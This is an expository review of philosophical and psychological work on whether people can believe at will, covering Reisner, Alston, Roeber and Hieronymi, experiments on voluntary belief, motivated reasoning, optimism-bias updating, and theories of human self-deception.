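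She can't determine from her evidence which to believe. She knows that if she believes the number will be 2, it will be, but this is not evidence that she will believe it. According to a seminar handout from Harvard University (2025), Reisner argues that she may permissibly believe either. He thinks that if 2 were the only stable answer, an automatic tendency to settle on stable beliefs might lead her to believe it. With two stable answers, she seems to need an ability to choose, like someone choosing between two equally good meals. Her mind might instead pick one at random, but Reisner thinks this suggestion is contrived.

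Reisner argues that an ability to choose what to believe in such cases would help someone who cared only about truth, so belief's aim at truth cannot rule it out. He does not claim that people have this ability. He calls such a choice a leap of knowledge, in contrast to a leap of faith. Readers have traditionally taken Søren Kierkegaard, the philosopher most associated with leaps of faith, to say that people can will themselves to believe what they consider absurd. In *Resolving to Believe*, Quanbeck argues that Kierkegaard held a more restricted and plausible view that still allows direct control over belief.

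Reisner's restrictions exclude even some beliefs that would make themselves true. He imagines that Robert has a rare illness from which patients recover only if they believe they will. When Robert's doctor explains this, Robert has no belief about whether he will recover. This gives him strong evidence that he won't, so he comes to believe he won't. The belief that he will recover would also make itself true, but he would have to go against his evidence to adopt it.

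Gregory Antill objects that Peels confuses two requirements: that a belief would be true if you held it, and that you have grounds for thinking it is true. A belief that would make itself true meets the first, but Antill argues that you can't believe something without meeting the second. Dr Transparent's offer cannot give you grounds both for thinking that you will get $10 and for thinking that you won't. One could reply by asking, as Velleman does, what error a person would avoid by refusing to form a belief she knows would be true.

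*“Believing at will is possible”−or is it?* raises a different problem. If you have the same justification just before you form a belief as when you form it, your view of the situation has not changed, so it is unclear what it means to say that you have started to believe. But what you expect could change. Before choosing, Alice would not be surprised by either 2 or −2. If she then comes to believe that the number will be 2, she will be surprised to see −2, even though her evidence has not changed.

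Reisner also considers offering Alice a prize if she believes the number will be −2. He thinks that, if she can choose at all, she could choose −2 for the prize and still believe something true. This looks like a counterexample to Hieronymi, since Alice would believe something for a practical reason. But if Alice knows that she can choose and that she wants the prize, she has evidence that she will choose −2, and therefore that the screen will show −2. She might then believe it because of this evidence, without needing to choose. Without a prize, she has no such evidence, but she also has no practical reason to prefer either number.

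### What "voluntary" means

Some of these philosophers disagree less than they seem to, because they use "voluntary" differently.

| What "voluntary" means | Are any beliefs voluntary in this sense? |
|---|---|
| Responsive to reasons, including evidence | Yes, on almost any view |
| Under indirect control | Yes, on almost any view |
| Directly caused by an intention to believe | Roeber says yes, Alston no |
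| Formed immediately for a practical reason | Hieronymi says no, Peels yes in special cases |

Ryan's dispute with involuntarists is largely verbal. Roeber points out that no intention causes the belief in her cases, and he takes involuntarists to claim nothing more than that. Bennett makes a similar point about James Montmarquet, who argued that belief and action are equally voluntary because reasons limit both. Bennett agrees that they do, but he uses "voluntary" to mean responsive to practical reasons in particular. Few involuntarists would object to Weatherson's cases, either, if he called them examples of indirect control. These differences in wording still matter because when people deserve blame for their beliefs may depend on the kind of control they have.

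Hieronymi and Roeber can also both be right. She denies that anyone can believe something for a reward, while he claims that someone can decide to believe what the evidence already seems to permit. When Roeber decides that Jones is guilty, he is trying to get the right answer, not to earn a reward.

Alston and Roeber, however, disagree about more than the meaning of "voluntary". Even if they agreed that it meant "directly caused by an intention to believe", Alston would say that Roeber either found Jones's guilt more likely and believed in it automatically, or merely accepted it without believing it. They disagree partly about whether a judgement is a belief, and partly about what happens in people's minds when they find the evidence inconclusive and try to decide. Neither a definition nor a survey of whether ordinary people think beliefs are voluntary can settle the second question. It would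 help to know whether people who decide in this way then expect different things and act differently, even though their evidence has stayed the same.

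## What control over belief have experiments found?

Alston and Roeber both relied on introspection, which is a poor guide to some mental processes. A better test would be to have people try to change a belief and then measure whether it changed. In most experiments on believing at will, researchers have instead asked people whether others can choose their beliefs, which is easier.

### What people say about choosing beliefs

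Erskine Bowles, President Bill Clinton's chief of staff, told a grand jury why he believed Clinton's denial of a relationship with Monica Lewinsky: "And if I didn't believe him, I couldn't stay. So I believe him." Turri, Rose and Buckwalter (2018) based the first of the seven experiments in *Choosing and Refusing* on this testimony. Some participants read a story in which a governor tells his staff that anyone who wants to stay must believe that a certain bill will pass, and Mrs Platters, who wants to stay, chooses to believe it. Other participants read versions in which the governor demanded something else, such as knowledge, intention or excitement.

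Participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They gave an average of 5.58 to the statement that Mrs Platters can choose to believe that the bill will pass, higher than for any of the nine other states. In a second experiment, she hears that people are more satisfied with life if they believe that humans will discover intelligent aliens in their lifetime, and the average rose to 6.0. Participants were less sure that her choice had worked. When asked whether she now believed the claim because she had chosen to, they gave an average of 4.97 for the claim about aliens, and their answers for the bill were not clearly above the neutral midpoint of 4.

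Another experiment involved no reward. Malcolm has planned a party in the park, and the forecast gives a 5, 50 or 95 per cent chance of rain. Participants rated whether he believes it will rain. The average rating was 5.63 when he saw a 5 per cent chance but told himself that he chose to believe it would rain, and 2.54 when he saw a 95 per cent chance but refused to believe it. Participants were more hesitant when he saw what looked like raindrops hitting the window sill and refused to believe it was raining, with an average rating of 3.94.

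Turri and colleagues conclude that belief at will must at least be conceivable, because people who understand the concept of belief would not so readily accept it if the concept ruled it out. They also conclude that some beliefs are probably voluntary, because people are generally good at working out what others believe.

The first conclusion gives some reason to doubt philosophers who think belief at will is obviously absurd. But Malcolm's own words were the best evidence participants had about what he believed. Someone who says "I choose to believe that he's innocent" may just be telling us what she believes, and we can accept that she believes it without thinking a decision produced the belief.

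In the last two experiments, Eric hears a stirring speech and chooses, "right now", to believe that we can do the impossible. Participants agreed that he immediately believed it, with an average rating of 5.74. When they could tick several descriptions of Eric, 57 of 60 ticked "believes", although "accepts" and "imagines" were also on the list. This seems to answer the objection that they were thinking of a slower process or of acceptance. However, they may have thought that the speech, which was designed to persuade Eric, had done so. And when Eric instead chose to *accept* that we can do the impossible, 41 of 61 participants still ticked "believes", so they may not have been drawing the distinction between believing and accepting that Alston relies on.

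Nottelmann, Booth and Lomholt tested whether people have direct control in mind when they call a belief chosen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their participants tended to say that a person had chosen a belief even when she had clearly acquired it indirectly, especially if they also held her responsible for it. This undermines the second conclusion of Turri and colleagues, because people may call something chosen without meaning that it was under direct control. For example, we say that people choose to lose weight, but we don't think they can do it just by deciding to.

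People may also use "believe" for more than one kind of state. *Evidence for Multiple Kinds of Belief in Theory of Mind* (Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo, 2025) reports three studies with 1,843 Americans. It contrasts Jane, who expects a Republican to win the next election because of her research, with Jack, who says the same mainly out of loyalty to his political group. The researchers predicted that people would find it natural to say that Jack decided to believe a Republican would win, but that Jane only decided to form a view about *whether* one would. Participants distinguished the two kinds of belief even when the believers were equally certain of the same claim. Eric's belief that we can do the impossible sounds more like Jack's than Jane's. If so, the participants who said Eric chose his belief could be right, and Alston could still be right about beliefs like Jane's.

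### Other people's beliefs and one's own

People think that others have less control over their beliefs than over their actions. In *Folk Attributions of Control and Intentionality Over Mental States*, Cusimano and Goodwin (2017) gave 149 people short stories with different endings. In one story, Katy struggles through a chemistry exam. Afterwards she shivers, feels angry with her professor, believes that he deserves a poor evaluation, or fills in a poor evaluation on her phone. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated control over beliefs at 5.09 on average, compared with 2.09 for reactions such as shivering, 4.26 for emotions and 6.32 for intentional acts.

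In seven studies with more than 3,500 participants, *People judge others to have more voluntary control over beliefs than they themselves do* (Cusimano and Goodwin, 2020) found that people thought others were more able to change their beliefs than they were to change their own. This held even when the other person shared the belief or was a close friend or partner. In one example from the paper's supplement, some people who believed that humans are warming the climate rated a statement that they could choose to believe the opposite if they wanted to. Others rated the same statement about another person.

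The participants in that study then wrote down what they had been thinking about. Those judging themselves more often mentioned evidence for the belief, while those judging someone else more often mentioned general ideas, for example that anyone can choose to believe anything. Cusimano and Goodwin conclude that people notice how their own evidence constrains what they believe, but don't assume the same of other people.

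This explanation is plausible and suggests that Turri and colleagues would have found less support for belief at will if they had asked people about their own beliefs. Cusimano told Eric Dolan of PsyPost (2020) that other research makes him think the feeling of little control is closer to the truth, but that psychologists have not settled the matter. People might feel unable to change a belief because they have never seriously tried.

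These studies measure people's opinions about control over belief, not the control itself, and participants were mostly judging characters in stories. A better test would ask people to try to change their own beliefs.

People's opinions about reasoning can still suggest what to test. *Psychological Freedom, Rationality, and the Naive Theory of Reasoning* (Cusimano, Zorrilla and colleagues, 2024) reports six experiments on what people think reasoning can do. Participants did not expect others to be able to reason their way to a belief that their evidence counted against. But they thought others could reach such a belief by avoiding thinking about the question, or by searching for some facts and suppressing others. Some psychologists have proposed a theory of belief that closely resembles this view.

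### Can people withhold belief from what they read?

Descartes thought that people first understand a claim and then decide whether to accept it. Spinoza thought that understanding a claim means believing it, and that people can reject it only afterwards. If Spinoza was right, people can't control whether they start to believe what they read, though they may have some control over whether they continue to believe it.

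In a 1990 experiment, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues taught participants supposed facts about the Hopi language, such as "A monishna is a star". Shortly after each sentence, a screen told participants whether it was true or false. Sometimes they then had to press a button when a tone sounded, which left them less time to think about what they had just learned. Later they had to say which sentences had been true.

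| | Not interrupted | Interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| True sentences remembered as true | 55% | 58% |
| False sentences remembered as false | 55% | 35% |
| False sentences remembered as true | 21% | 33% |

Interrupting people made them worse at remembering that false sentences were false, but not at remembering that true ones were true. Spinoza's theory predicts this. If people believe every sentence at first, only the false ones need further work, and an interruption should leave people still believing them.

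In 1993 Gilbert's team showed that this could affect people's decisions. Participants read crime reports in which red text marked false statements. These statements made the crime sound worse for some participants and less serious for others. Participants who had to watch for a particular digit while reading recommended about 11 years in prison when the false statements made the crime sound worse, and about 6 when they made it sound less serious. Those who could concentrate recommended about 7 and 6. Porot and Mandelbaum, in *Belief: Dumb, Cold, & Cynical*, take this as evidence that distracted readers believed the false statements, since they used them to reach further conclusions. They also point out that repeating a claim makes people rate it as more likely to be true, even when it is as absurd as "The Earth is a perfect square". But a higher rating need not mean belief, since someone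 whose credence rose from 0.01 to 0.03 would still think the claim was false.

Later studies suggest that Gilbert's result depends on the sentences he used. Learning that a monishna is not a star tells you almost nothing, so there is little to remember. In 2005 Uri Hasson, Joseph Simmons and Alexander Todorov used statements about people, including some that were informative even if false. Learning that a man does not own a television, for instance, tells you something unusual about him. With statements like these, interruption did not make people more likely to remember false ones as true.

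Tobias Richter and colleagues reported in 2009 that distracted people still rejected claims that their background knowledge gave them good reason to think false, such as that soft soap is edible. People were less inclined to believe what they were told when Chris Street and Daniel Richardson let them say they were unsure, instead of making them choose between true and false. Some of the apparent belief in earlier studies may therefore have been guessing.

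People can often withhold belief from what they read, most easily when they know something about the subject. But this does not show that they can do it at will. Gilbert's participants rejected a sentence because the screen marked it as false, which is a good reason to disbelieve it, and nobody asked them to disbelieve a sentence marked as true.

### A theory with two levels

In 2024 Joseph Sommer, Julien Musolino and Pernille Hemmer proposed a theory to explain why people can influence their beliefs but not simply choose them. They divide the processes behind belief into two levels. At Level 1, a person updates a belief on the evidence she has accepted, roughly as probability theory requires, and her wishes cannot affect this step. At Level 2, she searches for evidence, decides whether to trust it, thinks of possible explanations and judges what is relevant. Her wishes can affect any of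 these steps.

Suppose Nora's credence that her lost cat is alive is 0.5, so the odds are 1 to 1. A neighbour says she saw a grey cat that morning. Nora thinks this report is three times as likely if her cat is alive as if it is dead. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence, says that

new odds = old odds × how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true.

The odds become 3 to 1, and her credence rises to 0.75. According to the theory, her longing to see the cat again cannot raise it further at this step. But it might stop her from asking whether the reported cat wore a collar, or from remembering that another grey cat lives on the street. If she remembered the other cat, she might think the report only one and a half times as likely if her cat is alive as it would be if her cat were dead, and her credence would rise to 0.6.

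The theory fits Alston's examples well. A reader offered $500 million to believe that the United States isn't independent has a strong motive, but she already has overwhelming evidence that it is, and no source of evidence that it isn't. The theory fits Roeber's trial less easily, because it is about how confident evidence makes people, and Roeber might decide that Jones is guilty without becoming any more confident. If belief is something other than high confidence, the theory doesn't settle whether he could do this.

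The theory may be impossible to refute, because whenever a wish seems to affect a belief, Sommer and colleagues could say that it affected attention or memory first. A test would have to rule that out. Researchers could, for example, show people two red balls and two blue balls that a computer had drawn from one of two jars, one mostly red and the other mostly blue in the same proportion. The balls would stay on the screen, and participants would confirm that they pointed equally to both jars. Participants would then learn that they would win $50 if the balls had come from the mostly red jar. If they became more confident that the balls had come from that jar, while still judging the evidence to be evenly balanced, the wish would have affected updating itself.

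Porot and Mandelbaum reject the view that updating is always rational. They agree that people calmly revise most beliefs, such as which river is the longest in the world, but they think a separate mechanism protects beliefs that are central to how people see themselves. On their view, someone can accept evidence against such a belief and then hold it more firmly than before. A clear case of this would refute the two-level theory, unless the person had also found a new argument for her belief in the meantime.

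### Pascal's advice

If the theory is right, anyone who wants to believe something has to work at Level 2. Pascal recommended something similar in the seventeenth century. He argued that believing in God is prudent, and imagined a reader who agreed but could not believe. Pascal told this reader that his passions were the obstacle, so more proofs would not help. He advised him to copy people who had once been in the same position and had begun by acting as if they believed, taking holy water and having masses said.

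Someone who follows this advice hears different things, because he spends his time in church among believers, and he also behaves differently. Psychologists and political scientists have tested these two changes separately.

In September 2020, shortly before the American presidential election, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested whether changing what people watch changes what they believe. They recruited 763 regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative channel, and offered a random 40 per cent of them $15 an hour to watch up to seven hours a week of its rival CNN for a month. Compared with the rest, these viewers became 5 percentage points more likely to believe that some people suffer from long Covid, and 13 points less likely to agree that many more police officers would be shot if Joe Biden won. Two months later, many of the effects had faded and most of the viewers had gone back to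 their usual channels.

Paying people to watch the other side's news changed some of their beliefs, even though regular viewers tend to hold their political views firmly. But the researchers paid them only to watch CNN, and the viewers had not set out to change their minds. Someone who watched a channel *in order to* come to agree with it would know why she was watching, and might therefore trust it less. Pascal's reader has the same problem, unless he comes to think that the believers around him have noticed something he had missed.

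The second part of the advice resembles a 1959 experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith. They had students do an extremely dull task and then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next person that it was enjoyable. Those who got $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who got $20. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having acted against one's own opinion. Students who got $20 could tell themselves that they had lied for the money, but those who got $1 lacked that excuse, so they reduced the discomfort by changing their opinion of the task.

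In many later experiments, students wrote essays in favour of something they opposed, and those who felt free to refuse seemed to change their attitudes more. In 2024 David Vaidis, Willem Sleegers and a large team reported a replication by 39 laboratories in 19 countries, with 4,898 participants. Some wrote an essay against their own view after a reminder that they could decline, some wrote one on the experimenter's instructions, and others wrote about something neutral. Feeling free to refuse made no significant difference, but those who argued against their own view ended up closer to the position they defended than those who wrote about something neutral.

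The replication counts against Festinger's explanation, at least as applied to these essays, but not against Pascal's advice, because arguing for a view did shift people towards it. The simplest explanation is that a person who has to defend higher tuition fees thinks of arguments for them that she would not otherwise have considered, which is a Level 2 process. But taking holy water does not involve thinking of arguments, so the essays are only indirect evidence that religious practice leads to belief. Another limitation is that the researchers measured attitudes, and a student can become less hostile to higher fees without changing her mind about any fact.

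### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests whether anyone can believe something just by deciding to. To test this, researchers would have to give people evidence that leaves a question open, ask some of them to decide to believe one answer, and check whether they then believed it. No published experiment seems to have done this.

The main difficulty is finding out what participants believe. Paying people to believe something also gives them a reason to say they believe it when they don't. Peels avoids this problem in his thought experiment by giving Dr Transparent the power to read minds. Researchers could instead pay everyone the same for taking part, and later offer a bet. Suppose Roeber's brown object in the tree is equally likely to be a bird or a plastic bag, and a ticket pays $10 if it is a bird. Someone who is 50 per cent confident that it is a bird should pay no more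 than $5 for the ticket. If she had raised her confidence to 80 per cent, she should be willing to pay up to $8. If she were only pretending to be that confident, she would have to risk paying more than she thought the ticket was worth.

Participants might also imagine the bird vividly and mistake this for believing in it. *Why Can't We Just Believe What We Want?* points out that people offered a million dollars to imagine they were ten feet tall could easily do so, but they could not earn the money by believing it. On the paper's account, imagining and believing use the same ability to combine concepts, and nothing in a thought itself marks it as one or the other, so the mind has to work out which it is and sometimes gets it wrong. If that is right, a brain scan may not help tell them apart either. Researchers would need a comparison group who only imagined the bird, to see whether deciding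 to believe in it had any further effect on participants' bets.

Even a real change of belief might be indirect. In the few seconds after deciding, a participant could concentrate on the part of the object that looks like a wing. That would be a very fast version of the kind of control that Sommer and colleagues allow. To test this, a second comparison group could spend the same few seconds looking for signs of a bird. If its members became just as confident, we would not need to suppose that anyone had believed at will.

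Researchers would also find it hard to choose the right evidence, because the point at which evidence seems to permit either believing or suspending judgement may differ from person to person. If participants failed to choose what to believe, Roeber could say that the researchers had missed that point. A clear success would be more decisive, because a single case would refute involuntarism.

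## How does wanting a conclusion change a person's reasoning?

Motivated reasoning is reasoning that favours a conclusion because the person wants to reach it. Nora cannot simply choose to believe that her lost cat is alive, but wanting it to be alive may affect how she interprets the neighbour's report.

In the 1970s many psychologists doubted that wanting a conclusion changes a person's reasoning. A student who blames a bad mark on an unfair exam may be protecting her pride, but if she has always done well before, an unfair exam may simply seem the most likely explanation. Every experiment seemed open to both interpretations. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) thought the dispute had lasted because researchers had neglected how a wish might affect reasoning. She proposed that wishes influence which memories, beliefs and rules of inference a person uses.

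### Two kinds of goal

Kunda distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the correct conclusion, whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular conclusion. People can have both at once, like a father who badly wants both to know whether his son's cough is serious and to find that it isn't.

Researchers can create an accuracy goal by telling people they will have to justify their judgements. In the experiments Kunda reviewed, people who were told this relied less on first impressions, and less on ethnic stereotypes when marking essays. Philip Tetlock found that the warning worked only if it came before people saw the evidence, which suggests it made them take in the evidence more carefully. But trying harder does not always help. In another of Tetlock's studies, people who expected to justify their predictions gave more weight to irrelevant details.

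Kunda argued that people believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits". They look for a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and draw the conclusion they want only if they find one. A student who hopes to do well at university may remember her successes more readily than her failures, or think up a theory about why someone with her personality is bound to succeed. She feels objective because she does not notice that some of her other memories would support the opposite conclusion.

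*Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) describes two further limits. People may give up a favoured view when the evidence against it is overwhelming. They also have to act in the world, where the results can show them that a belief is false. For example, a man who wrongly thinks he is a gifted runner will find out at his first race.

Researchers disagree about which wishes have this effect. Kunda counted any wish about the outcome, including a coffee drinker's wish that coffee be harmless. Others think such a wish matters only if drinking coffee is part of how he sees himself.

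### Where a wish can enter

Suppose a newspaper accuses a politician Paul supports of taking bribes. His loyalty might affect what he remembers about her, what he reads next, how he judges the newspaper's evidence, and how far he then changes his mind. Hutmacher and colleagues find that the evidence for such effects differs a good deal between these stages.

Wanting a conclusion has only a weak effect on what people remember. A 1999 meta-analysis found that people remember information they agree with better than information they don't, but the effect was small and varied widely between studies. More recent work also suggests that selective memory often matters little.

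The evidence on what people choose to read and hear is more consistent. On average, they prefer sources that agree with them, in newspapers, online and among the people they spend time with. Even clinical psychologists show this preference when making a diagnosis. The strength of the preference again varies, and some people seek out opposing views to know what the other side is saying.

Results at both stages are hard to interpret. Paul might forget the accusation because he dislikes it, or remember every detail because he has spent so long rehearsing replies. If researchers count both as signs of motivated reasoning, they can't learn much from either result about whether it occurred.

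The clearest evidence that wanting a conclusion changes reasoning comes from the evaluation stage, which researchers have also studied most. People rate evidence as stronger when they like the conclusion it supports. This may partly reflect what they already believed, since it is reasonable to be more suspicious of a surprising result. The last stage, updating, is the most disputed. The two-level theory of Sommer and his colleagues implies that Paul's loyalty cannot affect updating at all.

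### Reasoning differently and reasoning more

Wanting a conclusion could change the standards a person uses. Paul might judge a politician he supports by how other politicians behave, and her rival by how politicians ought to behave. Each comparison is defensible, but he would be choosing whichever one gave him the conclusion he wanted.

Alternatively, he might use the same standards throughout but spend longer applying them to bad news. He would accept a story against the rival at once, and go through the story about his own candidate until he found a flaw. Hutmacher and colleagues point out that people may well do both, and that telling the two apart, which few studies have tried to do, would require a closer record of what people think as they evaluate something. Saucier, Walter and Demetriades, in *Thirty years since Kunda*, reviewed 143 studies of motivated reasoning in communication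 research and found that the studies paid too little attention to the reasoning itself.

In 1992 Peter Ditto and David Lopez published an experiment on how long people keep looking. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* reprints Daniel Gilbert's description of it. Participants thought they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. They put saliva on a test strip and waited to see if it turned green. Ditto and Lopez told some of them that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, which was good news for the first group and bad news for the second.

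Those hoping for green waited much longer before they accepted the result. In this experiment and a follow-up, people who got bad news were also more likely to repeat the test, rated it as less accurate, and thought of more unusual recent habits that might have affected it. They seem to have both looked longer and found reasons for doubt, as Kunda would expect.

It makes sense to double-check bad news about one's health, but the people with good news had much the same reason to check, because a deficiency that the test missed would also be dangerous. They still stopped sooner. Ditto and Lopez found something similar when they asked people to judge a student's intelligence by turning over cards, one at a time, that contained unfavorable information about him. People who disliked the student stopped after fewer cards than people who liked him.

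A little arithmetic shows how this habit can mislead someone who reads every result honestly. Suppose a test is wrong one time in five, and a woman who has the deficiency repeats it once after a bad result but never after a good one. If she believes any good result she gets, her chance of false reassurance rises from 20 per cent to

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36.

Her mistake is letting the second result replace the first, not repeating the test. If she gave both results their proper weight, the bad one and the good one would cancel out and leave her as worried as she was before the first test.

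### Good news and bad news about risk

Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011), in *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, tested whether wishes affect how people update their beliefs. They asked 19 people to estimate their chance of suffering each of 80 misfortunes, such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease. After each estimate, participants saw the average risk for people living in similar circumstances. Participants later estimated their own risks again.

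In the paper's illustration, someone who puts her risk of cancer at 40 per cent learns that the average is 30 and revises her estimate to 31. Someone who starts at 10 per cent sees the same figure and moves only to 14. Of the 19 participants, 15 revised their estimates more after good news than after bad. The gap between the first estimate and the average also predicted the size of the revision about twice as strongly for good news (a coefficient of 0.72) as for bad (0.33). Participants remembered the bad figures as well as the good ones, so forgetting does not explain the difference.

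Kunda's account suggests that people dismiss bad news by thinking of reasons why it does not apply to them. Kappes and Sharot (2018), in *The automatic nature of motivated belief updating*, tested whether people need to think of such reasons. For half of the events, 49 participants had to hold a code such as "fA72B6" in mind while they looked at the average risk. Holding the code reduced their average revision from 10.2 percentage points to 8.4, but the gap between revisions after good and bad news stayed about the same. In another experiment, showing the average risk for half a second instead of four seconds also reduced learning and left the gap intact.

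Kappes and Sharot conclude that people can discount bad news without reasoning about it. If so, the bias is automatic in one respect, because it takes little effort. But a reason such as "I don't smoke" may also take very little time to think of, and most participants remembered the codes easily enough to have had some attention to spare.

Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016) make a more basic criticism in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, where they argue that the whole pattern is a statistical artefact. They simulated people who responded to the figures perfectly rationally, and according to Medical Xpress (2016), the simulated people showed the same apparent optimism.

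For example, suppose Nora thinks that the average person has a 40 per cent risk of some disease. Because she doesn't smoke, she takes her own odds to be half the average person's, which makes her own risk 25 per cent. She then learns that the average is really 30 per cent. This is good news, and she rationally lowers her own estimate to 18 per cent. But the researchers compare the 30 per cent with her first estimate of her own risk, 25 per cent, and record that she received bad news and moved 7 points the wrong way. If more people think they are safer than average than think they are at greater risk, such mistakes will make people in general seem to resist bad news.

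The same mistake should make people look pessimistic about welcome events. As predicted, Shah and colleagues found that people appeared to learn less from good news than from bad when the event was something like living past 90. Discover's *The Myth of the Optimism Bias?* adds that if the task cannot measure optimism, the many brain-scanning studies that rely on it cannot be interpreted.

In *Optimistic update bias holds firm* (2017), Neil Garrett and Tali Sharot replied that Shah's experiments on welcome events had flaws, and that correcting them revealed optimism there too. They also argued that the simulations used settings that did not match how real participants answered. Garrett (2017) describes the most direct answer to the problem in Nora's case. The researchers asked people to estimate the average person's risk as well as their own, and sorted the news into good and bad using each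 estimate in turn. People favoured good news either way.

That deals with the sorting mistake, but the dispute has continued. In 2022 Jason Burton and colleagues, including Shah, reported the same asymmetry for neutral events, where people have nothing to hope for, so a wish could not have caused it. Garrett and Sharot (2023) repeated the test and found no asymmetry. *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* compared people's revisions with those Bayes' rule would require and found widespread conservatism, meaning people generally revised too little.

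The case for biased updating is therefore weaker than one would expect from the number of studies, because so many of them used the same task. Kappes and Sharot found that the asymmetry persisted when people had to remember a code, but this does not show whether it comes from biased updating or from the way researchers sort the answers. An asymmetry caused by the sorting would also persist, because it would not depend on deliberation.

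### Beliefs with benefits and costs

Economists traditionally assumed that people value accurate beliefs because they help them get other things they want. Some now propose that people also benefit directly from holding certain beliefs. In 1982 George Akerlof and William Dickens imagined workers in a hazardous plant who prefer to think it is safe. The belief spares them fear, but they may then fail to buy safety equipment when it becomes available. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole added that confidence can motivate people. A student who tends to put off work may study more if she overestimates her ability, so the belief could help her even if she took no pleasure in it.

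A simple model shows how such a trade-off works. Tom is opening a café, and his evidence supports a credence of *p* that it will survive. He holds a credence of *q*. Each increase in *q* gives him comfort or energy at a rate *s*, while *k* measures how much he loses through bad decisions as *q* moves away from *p*. Suppose he ends up with the *q* that maximises

*s*·*q* − (*k*/2)(*q* − *p*)².

At the maximum, a little more confidence brings exactly as much benefit as harm, so *s* = *k*(*q* − *p*), which gives

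*q* = *p* + *s*/*k*.

If *p* is 0.3, *s* is 0.1 and *k* is 0.5, Tom's credence is 0.5. That credence is worth 0.04 to him, compared with 0.03 for the accurate one. A credence of 0.7 would also be worth only 0.03.

Because the penalty for an error grows with its square, a very small departure from the evidence does almost no harm. The model therefore predicts some bias whenever confidence is at all pleasant or useful, and less bias as mistakes become more harmful. If *k* rises to 2 because Tom is about to borrow against his house, his credence should be only 0.35. By contrast, a voter's mistaken belief about a candidate does him very little harm, since his vote will almost certainly not decide the election.

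Some evidence supports the second prediction. Hutmacher and colleagues cite studies in which paying people for accuracy reduced motivated reasoning, at least somewhat. But raising the chance that the Family Radio members' belief would cost them money had no detectable effect.

The formula does not explain how Tom arrives at 0.5. To work it out, he would need to know that his evidence supports 0.3, and it is hard to see how he could know that and remain more confident. Economists usually reply that the formula describes the outcome, not his thinking. Bénabou and Tirole suggest a mechanism in which people avoid dwelling on bad news and so tend to forget it. Florian Zimmermann found something like this in 2020. People who learned that they had done badly on an intelligence test lowered their opinion of themselves at first, but much of the change had gone a month later, and they recalled the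 result less well than people who had done well. This mechanism works best on people who don't realize they forget bad news, because someone who does realize it should not be very reassured when he can't remember any.

### Why people might reason this way

The comfort Tom gets from his belief does not obviously explain why evolution would have left people open to such errors. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011) argue in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better. A liar has to keep the truth in mind while hiding it, and nervousness may give him away. Someone who believes his own story has neither problem, and others may punish him less if they learn it is false. He can also show more confidence than he has earned, which tends to impress people.

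Scientific American's *Living a Lie* reports a study that followed almost 1,000 Australian schoolboys for two years. Boys who overrated their athletic ability became more popular, but those who overrated their intelligence did not, perhaps because the other boys cared more about sport. The result fits the persuasion theory better than the idea that overconfidence keeps up effort, since overconfident boys did no better afterwards at sport or in their studies. But the study did not manipulate anyone's confidence, and boys who overrated themselves may have differed from the others in ways that made them popular.

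Dunning (2011), in *Get thee to a laboratory*, argues that the theory needs direct experimental tests and that many findings in psychology count against it. He also suggests that a person could deceive others well by not caring what is true. For example, a salesman who has never asked himself whether a car is reliable isn't hiding any nervousness and doesn't need to convince himself first.

The persuasion theory also has trouble explaining motivated reasoning that nobody else will hear about. *Why Motivated Reasoning?*, a blog post, gives the example of someone playing a computer game at ten in the evening who knows he should go to bed, but tells himself that this isn't a natural stopping point and that half an hour won't matter. The post adds that people often make excuses when an apology would plainly serve them better with others.

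According to the post, motivated reasoning is a by-product of how people pursue pleasure. They have an old capacity to seek whatever feels good soon, and a newer one to plan far ahead. The thought "half an hour won't matter" removes the objection to another turn of the game, so the older capacity favours that thought as it would any other means to the same pleasure. A commenter on the post goes further and suggests that people learn from reward which thoughts to have, much as they learn which actions to take. If thinking about an unpaid bill is unpleasant, they learn to think about something else. On this view, motivated reasoning need not be useful itself, because it comes with a way of learning that is useful overall.

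Some evidence for this comes from simple learning tasks with abstract symbols. People often learn more from results that are better than they expected than from worse ones, even though their self-image is not involved. But Hutmacher and colleagues note that nobody knows whether this has the same cause as motivated reasoning about politics or health. Another commenter asks why gamblers overrate their next lottery ticket, since the belief seems to gain them nothing. The natural answer is that hoping to win is pleasant, but if that pleasure counts as a gain, the by-product theory can account for almost any comforting belief, which makes it harder to test.

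More than one of these theories may be true. People may have acquired the tendency as a by-product of how they learn and then found it useful for persuading others. The theory that it exists mainly to keep people trying seems least likely, since the gamer's excuses stop him from doing what he had planned.

### Must self-deception be intended?

Suppose a man's wife has started coming home late and taking phone calls in the garden. Anyone else would suspect an affair, but he has convinced himself that she is busy at work. We would say he is deceiving himself. If that is like deceiving another person, he must believe that she is having an affair and intentionally get himself to believe that she isn't.

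This leads to two paradoxes. First, a liar believes one thing while his victim believes the opposite, so a man who lies to himself would have to believe both that his wife is having an affair and that she is not. Second, a trick rarely works on someone who knows about it, and he would know about this one because he would be carrying it out.

Defenders of the intentional view usually reply that a person's mind can be divided. Davidson thought that the mind can have partly separate regions, so that a man can hold two contradictory beliefs as long as he never puts them together. His belief that his wife is unfaithful would then move him to cultivate the belief that she is faithful. Von Hippel and Trivers similarly suggest that a person may remember something unconsciously but not consciously.

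In 1979 Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim claimed to have found such a division. They played participants recordings of voices, including each participant's own. Some failed to identify their own voice even though their skin conductance rose when they heard it, as people's usually does. Gur and Sackeim inferred that these participants both believed and disbelieved that the voice was theirs. But a bodily response is not a belief, and as with the card players in Iowa, it may show only that something about the stimulus affected them.

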